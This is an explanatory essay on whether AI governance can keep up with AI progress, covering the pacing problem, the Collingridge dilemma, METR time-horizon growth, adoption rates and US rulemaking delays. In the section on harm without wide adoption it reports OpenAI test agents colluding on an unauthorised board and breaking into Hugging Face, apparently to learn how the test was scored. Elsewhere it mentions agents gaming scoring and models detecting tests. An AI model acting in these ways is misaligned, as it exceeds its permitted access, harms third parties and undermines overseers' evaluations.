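# Can AI governance keep pace with AI? Slow institutions, fast technology and missing concepts

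## What does it mean for institutions to keep pace with a technology?

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, court decisions, technical standards and voluntary promises that societies use to try to steer artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change, often within months. Writers who look further ahead also discuss transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

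Critics of AI governance usually say it is too slow, because models change in months and statutes take years. A less common criticism, which is harder to test, is that legislators, judges and voters lack the concepts to discuss what is coming and would struggle even with more time. Judging either criticism requires some idea of what keeping pace would mean. Most thinking on that question predates the current AI boom and developed in response to cars, nuclear power, early computers and nanotechnology.

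### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call it the "pacing problem" when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) collects essays on the problem by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. In it, Gary Marchant argues that technology has sped up, citing exponential trends in areas such as computing power and DNA sequencing. He also argues that oversight has slowed down, with legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts all taking longer to react than they did some decades ago. If he is right about oversight, the gap would widen even if technology moved at a steady speed.

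Andrew Askland writes in the volume's introduction that a regulation often describes a technology as it is at one moment. Later versions of the technology no longer match the regulation's terms, so the regulation stays in force but applies to little.

Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, treats it as normal for rules to follow inventions and uses the term "pacing problem" only for a lag that is unreasonably long. Regulators sometimes wait on purpose, because an early rule can stifle something useful or waste everyone's effort on a product that fails, and hard evidence about risks tends to come only with wide use. A delay alone therefore doesn't show that regulators failed. It also matters what they learned by waiting and what damage people suffered in the meantime.

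Whether institutions keep pace also depends on what counts as a rule. Hard law means binding rules that courts or agencies can enforce, such as statutes and regulations. Soft law means guidelines, principles, codes of conduct, private standards and voluntary commitments, which nobody can enforce directly but which can still create obligations. Marchant's example, in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), is stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed the agreed standards. He favours soft law for AI because hard law can take so long. About fifteen years after some of his colleagues insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, the United States still had none specific to it. But when he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about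 two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure that the programme delivered what it promised, so much of soft law may do very little even though it arrives sooner.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulating earlier only partly solves the problem of laws that come too late. The best-known explanation comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what the harms are and be able to change the technology, but they can rarely do both at once. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

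*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, leaded petrol or what driving would do to social life. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but they had become very hard to change.

Regulating a technology early means that lawmakers decide when they have the most power over it and know the least about it. They may forbid the wrong thing, or base legal duties on a feature that engineers drop the following year.

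Changing a technology gets harder with time because other technologies, businesses and habits grow up around it and have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point out that he also saw other obstacles, which later writers tend to leave out. Competition between firms or countries can narrow the options because everyone races to perfect the same design. Experts with a stake in a technology can shield it from criticism. Projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct when they turn out to be mistakes.

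He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought better forecasting was hopeless for a new technology. A decision is "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and people can also undo it quickly and cheaply. In practice, this means keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs, and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones.

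Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and that nobody can work out how much to buy. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have budgeted for monitoring it. If the mistakes that turn up are trivial, the money spent on being able to fix them is wasted. Deciding how corrigible a technology should be therefore requires some ability to predict its effects, which Collingridge said we lack. Croy concludes that predictability is a matter of degree (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908) and that developers should at least include some corrigible designs among those they pursue. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the dilemma, leaving a trade-off that is worse for some technologies than for others.

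*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation to see which technologies regulators handled well. They did comparatively well when a new technology carried a familiar kind of risk, such as a new engine whose exhaust has effects chemists already understand. They did worse when the way the technology caused harm was newly discovered, when the risk depended heavily on how people and governments reacted to the technology, and when the technology was a "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" set of capabilities. That last description fits general-purpose AI well, so AI as a whole is probably among the more difficult technologies to regulate. Particular harms from AI may still be easier to deal with if they are already familiar, such as fraud committed with a chatbot.

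### Policy vacuums and conceptual muddles

So far, the problem has been that institutions don't know enough about a technology's effects. In a 1985 essay about computers, the philosopher James Moor identified a different shortage, which links the complaint about slow institutions to the complaint about missing concepts.

Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, starts from what he calls a policy vacuum. Computers give people new capabilities, and so new choices, and often no policy covers those choices or the existing policies seem inadequate. Moor argues that applying established principles usually fails to fill this vacuum, because there is often a conceptual vacuum behind it. A question that seems clear at first turns out to be confused when somebody tries to answer it.

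His example is the protection of computer programs. A legislature that wants to protect them as intellectual property first has to settle what a program is. If a program is like an idea or an algorithm, nobody owns it. If it is the expression of an idea, the traditional protection is copyright, and if it is a process, the traditional protection is patent. Examining a program cannot settle whether the version a machine reads is a copy of the version a human wrote. Somebody has to choose how to conceive of a program, and the choice affects what the facts are as well as which rule applies. It determines when two programs count as the same, which a court has to know before it can establish how many copies exist.

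Moor also described a case where no such problem arises. If a burglar steals an office's computers, the concepts are clear and the law of theft already applies, because it is incidental that the stolen goods are computers. This example is a useful check on claims about AI, since a harm can involve a very new machine without creating a policy vacuum.

More staff and quicker procedures can fill a policy vacuum if only a rule is missing. But if the vacuum stems from a conceptual muddle, quicker procedures will produce a rule with the wrong categories sooner. Moor mentions the popular picture of computers as number crunchers. Someone who held that view might write a policy giving mathematical and scientific uses priority over word processing. They could write it promptly and coherently, but it would still rest on a mistake about what computers are.

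Speed can also create muddles where there were none. Moor expected computers to begin as tools for standard jobs and then change the nature of those jobs. For years people had asked how efficiently computers count votes. In the 1984 US presidential election, television networks used computer projections to announce the winner while people in over half the states were still voting, and the question became what a fair election is.

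### Five steps of response

David Rejeski, in the volume Marchant and colleagues edited, complains of an "interminably long process of issue identification, analysis, recommendations, and implementation". Dividing the process slightly differently, into five steps, helps show where a response breaks down.

1. Notice. Officials have to learn that a capability or a harm exists, and much of what computers do is invisible. Moor tells of a Texas oil company that kept losing auctions for leases in Alaska until it discovered that a rival bidder was tapping its data lines. A regulator can be in the same position for years.
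2. Describe. Somebody has to say what kind of thing this is, in words that a rule can use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act dealt with systems designed for specific purposes and contained no definition of general-purpose AI. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), recounts how this omission haunted the last weeks of negotiation, by which time ChatGPT was in wide use.
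3. Decide. Legislators or regulators choose among the options, one of which is to wait. Disagreement and lobbying can stall them. Margan describes firms, with Uber as the model, that grow fast in a legal grey area until they have too many users for anyone to ban them. Poor evidence can also settle the matter wrongly: Genus and Stirling recall that the findings of one dominant expert on environmental lead in the 1930s led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure.
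4. Implement. A decision needs detailed duties, test methods, staff and guidance. Under ordinary rulemaking, regulators may spend months or years on a draft before the public sees it, and where a technology cuts across several industries the agencies also have to sort out whose job it is.
5. Enforce. Inspectors have to find violations and make the violator stop or pay. They may lack the access or the skill, or the instrument may give them nothing to enforce, as with most of the soft-law programmes in Marchant and Gutierrez's survey.

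Delays at these steps add up, but a mistake in describing the problem is worse because it affects every later step. Even a well-funded agency with excellent inspectors cannot enforce a duty against a kind of system that the legal text leaves out. In court, the steps are compressed. A judge notices a problem when somebody sues, then has to describe it and decide it in one ruling, even if the judge is not ready to.

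### Three standards of keeping pace

People who disagree about whether law keeps up often apply different tests, of which there are at least three.

- Timeliness: a rule exists before serious harm occurs.
- Fit: the rule still matches the technology, and what is known about it, when the rule takes effect.
- Correction: institutions find and repair errors faster than harm accumulates.

Timeliness is what most people seem to have in mind, and it is the standard that Collingridge's dilemma makes so hard to meet.

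A law can stop fitting its circumstances even when the technology has not changed. Marchant gives the example of American air pollution law. Congress tied the requirements for cleaning up regional air to a particular ozone standard and did not provide for changes to that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review it periodically. Once the agency revised the standard, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd.

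Correction, which is closest to what Collingridge wanted, depends on how fast an agency acts compared with how fast use of the technology grows. Suppose that use of a harmful product doubles every six months and an agency needs two years to act. By the time it acts, use is sixteen times what it was when the agency first noticed it. If use doubled every ten years, the same delay would mean an increase of about 15 per cent. An agency can therefore keep pace with one technology and fall far behind another while working in the same way.

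An institution can do badly on timeliness but well on correction, as the regulation of cars shows. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up, but that regulators did catch up. The growth in driving made it easier to argue for pollution controls, and engineers showed that cleaner cars were feasible at moderate cost. Across environmental regulation generally, the article judges that cleaner technology has roughly offset growing use, perhaps with a slight net gain for the environment.

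As the article itself states, this counts as success only if the damage does not cause a sudden collapse or become irreversible. Even with cars, later controls did nothing for people whose health exhaust had already ruined. When a harm is permanent, correcting the rule afterwards can prevent a repetition but cannot repair the loss, so institutions again need a rule in advance, based on what they know at the time.

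## How large is the gap between AI progress and lawmaking?

The time a law took to pass is easy to look up, but the speed of AI progress is harder to measure. Many people who estimate it use the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need to do them. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps and gives results for new models.

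The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them, and for most tasks it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times. An AI agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter.

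A model's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon still cannot do everything a person does in two hours. The people METR times come to each task without background, so they work more like new hires than like people who know the project. The tasks also have clear criteria that a program can check, which much office work lacks. Results vary a lot even on such tasks. On those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

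### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks for its Time Horizon 1.1 release. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period (which METR rounds to seven months), 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

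Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results file, reports that METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, using data up to April 2026.

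The 89-day figure is the least certain of these, partly because it covers the shortest period and partly because it depends on which tasks METR uses. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Switching to the newer set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

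*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent check, supports METR's doubling times more strongly than the horizons themselves. METR treats each human completion time as exactly known, although some are based on few attempts and some on guesswork. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The check could not rule out that METR had hired more capable people for the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate as well.

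METR's tasks have also become too easy for the newest models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the newest models fail few. Its January suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

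METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

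### What happens while legislators work

If a law takes L months to enter into force and the time horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and many of its duties apply only later.

| Doubling time | Growth over 39 months | Growth over 19.5 months |
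|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 48 times | about 7 times |
| 4 months | about 860 times | about 29 times |
| 89 days | about 10,000 times | about 100 times |

The seven-month row best matches what happened while the EU wrote the AI Act, since it reflects the average pace from 2019 to 2025. The other rows are projections for a bill that starts now and takes as long as the Act did, assuming a steady rate of progress throughout. Nobody has observed an 89-day doubling time lasting close to 39 months, so the 10,000 figure deserves little weight.

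Halving the delay reduces the growth factor to its square root, from 860 to 29. Faster procedure therefore helps a great deal, but a law that took 19.5 months would still apply to models with horizons 29 times as long as those its drafters knew. To keep growth to no more than tenfold, legislators would have to finish within about 23 months if horizons double every seven months, or about 13 months if they double every four.

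The calculation is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because d is in the exponent, where small errors produce large errors in the result. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Growth over 39 months is about 2,200-fold with the shorter doubling time and about 170-fold with the longer one.

The formula also assumes that d stays constant, but d might shrink if AI speeds up AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the staff concluded in November that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The economists Alex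 Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

### Why 860 times the horizon is not 860 times the problem

A tenfold increase in time horizon is a bigger achievement at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about two and thirty minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth during the AI Act's passage was probably in this easier range, since METR estimates the time horizon of the first GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. The growth in time horizons shows how much longer the tasks have become, but it doesn't measure exactly how much more able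 the models are.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI agents in their own research. He finds that agents reached 80 per cent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of this gap arises because task length is measured differently. METR times outsiders, and an expert who knows a project can finish a task up to ten times faster, but that would not account for the whole gap.

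OpenAI's agents are nevertheless improving at longer work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), their estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam notes that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Both can be true if agents succeed more often on long tasks but still fail too many short ones to count as reliable. The formula depends only on the rate of growth. If the horizon on real work doubled every ten months, for example, it would grow about 15 times during a lawmaking process of 39 months.

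METR's figures also do not measure risk, because most harms depend on things the figures leave out: who has access to a model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. A model with a long horizon may do little damage if its developer restricts who can use it, and one with a short horizon can still help a fraudster write convincing letters.

The arithmetic in the table applies most directly to rules tied to a specific level of AI capability, such as those that list which tasks count as dangerous or set the tests a model has to pass. It matters less for rules about outcomes. A ban on selling stolen data, for example, applies whichever model helped the thief. Better models can still make such rules harder to enforce.

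### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to compare the speed of lawmaking with that of model development, because society changes when people adopt a technology, and adoption is much slower than invention.

The term "AI progress" often covers several distinct processes. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn these into products, people and firms start using the products, and organisations eventually restructure around them. Benchmarks mostly measure the first. The later steps can take a long time. Factories had access to electric power for decades before it raised productivity much, because the gains came only after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

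Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar limits. In medicine and other areas where mistakes have serious consequences, users and regulators want evidence that a system is reliable, and a model that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to use. Developers often need experience in real settings to make a system reliable enough, and they can gather it only as fast as people will tolerate the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but they expect the change to take decades, giving governments time to watch what happens and respond.

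If they are right, d should be the doubling time of use, which can be roughly estimated from 2026 figures. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census data covered in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, the share doubles in about 28 months, so if a law took 39 months, use would grow by a factor of 2.7 in that time. Large companies are moving a little faster. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, which implies doubling in about 21 months. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

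These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor quite strongly. A gap of 2.7 times is uncomfortable, but it looks much closer to the gap with cars than to a gap of 860 times.

The share of firms using AI probably understates the change, though, because a firm that tries a chatbot once counts as much as one that hands its accounts to agents. When a provider upgrades the model behind its product, existing customers can get the new capabilities without deciding to adopt anything. Use can also rise very quickly where staff know the tools and don't need permission. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62 per cent in a month. OpenAI is not a typical employer, but the use of AI inside AI companies affects how soon the next models arrive.

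### Harm without wide adoption

AI can cause some harms even when hardly anyone has adopted it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation from one another on a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

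Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Slow adoption of AI had given nobody extra time, because the attack came from one company's test and Hugging Face had not chosen to use the agents involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that breaking into computers was illegal long before these agents existed, and that better security protects against all kinds of intruders. OpenAI also responded within weeks. Its staff were already doing more work on safety and alignment, and OpenAI says this work grew significantly faster after the incident. But a company's quick response doesn't speed up lawmaking, and a future intrusion might do irreparable damage.

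The objection works better for some risks than for others. When harm grows with the number of users, as with effects on jobs or schooling, legislators have years to act, and the formula should use the time it takes for the number of users to double. If a few people or a single laboratory could do serious damage with the most capable model, what matters is how fast the models improve, and a law passed only after wide adoption will come too late. Cyberattacks seem to belong in this second group, and biological weapons would too if models came to provide enough help in making them.

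### What experts expected

A survey of European specialists gives some idea of how people close to AI policy see the gap. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out the range of expert opinion on a policy question. They invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round in April and May 2024 and 19 answered the second in May and June. The 29 different people who took part were mostly academics, officials and staff of think tanks and NGOs, and only three came from industry.

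In the first round, the panel rated a statement that AI development over the next ten years would be "too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps". Forty-five per cent thought this likely, 36 per cent thought it very likely, and the remaining 18 per cent were neutral. Eighty-six per cent called it undesirable.

The panel was small, and about one in nine of those invited answered the first round, so the results cannot show what experts in general believe. The statement was also worded loosely enough that someone could agree with it while expecting only minor gaps. One respondent commented that the claim that regulation always lags is old and not universally true, because technology-neutral laws set out values that new technologies have to meet.

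Most of the same people seem to have expected governments to fall behind but thought other problems were more pressing. When they were asked to pick the three most important gaps in the EU's approach to AI regulation, only 23 per cent included the pace of technology, while 55 per cent chose the concentration of power in the largest US companies and 45 per cent chose the lack of ways for citizens to take part.

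In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep EU regulation responsive to new developments. Eighty-four per cent of respondents rated it important to give national authorities and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, enough resources for enforcement. Only 61 per cent rated it important to define AI in technology-neutral terms. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, came last. The respondents answered before the AI Act entered into force, and several already complained that the EU had enforced its data protection law weakly.

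## Why do legislatures and agencies take so long?

Major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the EU's 39 months on the AI Act were not unusual. Some scholars blame the number of people who must agree, or the procedures that agencies must follow. Others think governments can move quickly when politicians want them to, which would make much of the delay a choice. Most of the measurements below come from the United States, where researchers can search decades of published federal rules, so they may not hold for Europe or China.

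### How many actors have to agree

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains why some governments rarely change their policies. A veto player is a person or body that can block a change. A US federal law needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and usually the president. A bill can also stall in committee or fail to get the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. The stages at which someone can stop a bill are called veto points.

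Adding a veto player doesn't always make change harder, because the distance between the players' ideals matters as well as the number of players. Suppose AI laws run from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict), the present law is at 3, and each player accepts any law closer to its own ideal than the present one. A House whose ideal is 5 accepts anything between 3 and 7. A Senate whose ideal is 8 accepts anything above 3, so the two can agree on any law between 3 and 7. A president whose ideal is 6 would accept everything in that range and so makes no difference. A president whose ideal is 4 narrows the range to between 3 and 5. A president whose ideal is 2 rejects every law that the other two would accept, so the law stays at 3.

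The theory predicts how far a law can move rather than how long the move takes. Delay arises when the players bargain, or when one side expects a better deal later. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) describes Democrats in September as ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber from January. Committees have also slowed AI bills by fighting over who should lead, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026).

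### Attention comes in bursts

Legislators can deal with only a few subjects at a time. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that Congress takes up an issue when people see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. He called such a moment a policy window, which may soon close. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy in many areas barely moves for years and then changes a great deal at once, often when a subject that a few specialists had been managing suddenly gets wide attention.

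American coal mining went through one of these bursts. People already knew that coal mines were dangerous, but it took a 1968 explosion that killed 78 miners in Farmington, West Virginia, to make Congress care enough to act. It passed a mine safety law the following year. The Bureau of Mines, part of the US Department of the Interior, typically proposed three or four rules a year, but *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) counted 11 in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972.

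In September 2026, warnings from industry leaders made some members of Congress suddenly eager to legislate on AI, but most of them were leaving Washington that week until after the November election. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before then concerned the electricity costs of AI.

### Who has the expertise

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies and advise its members, under a board with equal numbers from both parties. A new Republican majority, which had promised to cut spending, ended its funding in 1995. Critics had complained that the Office's studies often arrived too late for the debates they were supposed to inform, so keeping it open might not have made Congress any faster. But members would still have had technical advice from people with no stake in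 the outcome.

Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies with the most to gain or lose from regulation, and that company-sponsored briefings make up for the shortage of technical knowledge in Congress. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a year and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it concerned AI. Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them.

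Hiring independent experts would only partly solve this, because the companies also hold much of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, says that outsiders often lack information developers have about what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Companies also have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Outside researchers can't simply build their own for comparison, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

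### The evidence dilemma

Even an official with good advisers may have reason to wait. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the choice this creates for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful and that can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that a rule would have prevented. Collingridge's dilemma was mainly about losing the power to change a technology, but waiting for evidence risks harm even if the technology stays easy to change.

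Evidence arrives slowly partly because tests done before release poorly predict what happens afterwards. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A regulator who relied on the benchmarks would have learned of the problem only from users. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

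Acting early has already caused some problems. Several rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it do more computation while it answers, so a model below the threshold can be more capable than the drafters expected.

Reviewing the evidence also takes time. The 2026 report appeared in February and covers work published before December 2025. The previous edition came out in January 2025. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between yearly editions.

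The dilemma is much less severe for rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to report serious incidents or to publish the results of safety tests. These rules create some paperwork for companies and may reveal some of their secrets. Uncertainty about risks is a good reason to delay a ban, but regulators don't need to know how dangerous a model is before asking for this information. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the EU and the United States have all begun to introduce measures of this kind.

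### What an agency has to do to make a rule

After Congress passes a law, agencies usually write the detailed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from the public, and then issues a final rule with an explanation. This process, which lawyers call notice and comment, was often quick in the 1950s.

Courts and presidents have since added to the work. In the early 1970s, federal judges in Washington developed "hard look" review, which requires an agency to explain its decision in detail, consider alternatives and justify any departure from earlier policy. If the agency fails to do this, a judge can cancel the rule or send it back. Presidents from Nixon onwards had the White House budget office review important rules, and Carter required cost-benefit analyses for major ones. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions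 a worker safety rule that spent three years in White House review. Public comments also take time. The Fish and Wildlife Service received more than 600,000 on its proposal to protect polar bears, and staff had to find the small share that were substantive.

AI could speed up some of this. Experts quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) say federal employees have used it for years in developing regulations, but they warn that using it to cut regulations could expose agencies to more legal risk. Faster drafting won't help much if the agency cannot explain to a judge why it chose the rule.

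For forty years, under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion. This complicates AI regulation, because an agency that applies an old statute to AI will often depend on a disputed reading.

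*Loper Bright* may also change how agencies make policy. Yackee and Yackee interviewed eleven Interior Department regulators in 2010 and asked whether informal guidance could replace notice and comment. None of them thought so, largely because courts deferred to rules that had gone through the full procedure. The decision removed much of that deference. Agencies might respond by relying more on guidance, or by spending even longer on each rule to prepare for court.

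### Has rulemaking seized up?

Many American lawyers believe that these burdens have more or less paralysed the agencies. They call this "ossification", a medical metaphor that the lawyer Donald Elliott used at a conference in 1990. In a 1992 article, Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had become so rigid and burdensome over the previous fifteen years that agencies failed to regulate, took too long, gave up on proposals, or avoided the procedure by making policy informally. He blamed the courts most, because agencies that expect a lawsuit spend huge effort on a written record that could survive one.

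Yackee and Yackee tested this by collecting every notice-and-comment rule they could find from the Interior Department between 1950 and 1990, which came to 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. They chose Interior because it is old enough to allow a comparison and regulates many things, from grazing to endangered species. If McGarity was right, rulemaking should look worse after 1975.

| Interior Department rules | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
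|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final | 89% | 88% |
| Finished within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Finished within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The number of rules per year also rose, by more than half, and agencies abandoned hardly any more proposals than before. They had become slower, but they still finished about 90 per cent of rules within two years, and only 17 rules took five years or more. Agencies spent some of the extra time writing explanations. In 1959, an agency could deal with public comments on a final rule in one sentence, without saying whether it had received any.

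The Yackees conclude that the evidence for ossification is fairly weak. That seems right for the claim that agencies had stopped making rules, but it seems to understate the slowdown, since the share of rules finished within 200 days fell by half. McGarity told them they had tested the wrong claim. His claim was that rulemaking was worse than it should be, and they doubted whether anyone could test that.

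The law professor Richard Pierce raised a more damaging objection in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He says that the thesis was always about the hundred or so high-stakes rules a year, and that averaging them with thousands of routine ones hides how long they take. He also says that the Yackees started timing rules too late. In a study of 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, Wendy Wagner and colleagues found that the agency spent about four years on a rule before proposing it and another year and a half afterwards. Pierce applies the same ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its rules took six to eight years. That conclusion is doubtful, because Wagner's rules dealt with toxic air pollution and many of Interior's were much simpler. But he is right to count the years before a proposal, because a company waiting for rules on AI, or a person whom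 AI has harmed, has to wait through them too.

In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce also proposes judging agencies' slowness by statutory deadlines, which they rarely meet. This measure is flawed because Congress sometimes sets deadlines that no agency could meet.

Other tests are mostly evidence against the thesis. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. William Jordan examined 61 cases in which a Washington appeals court sent rules back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found that in all but five the agency kept at least part of what it wanted. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found evidence that state agencies still issue many rules.

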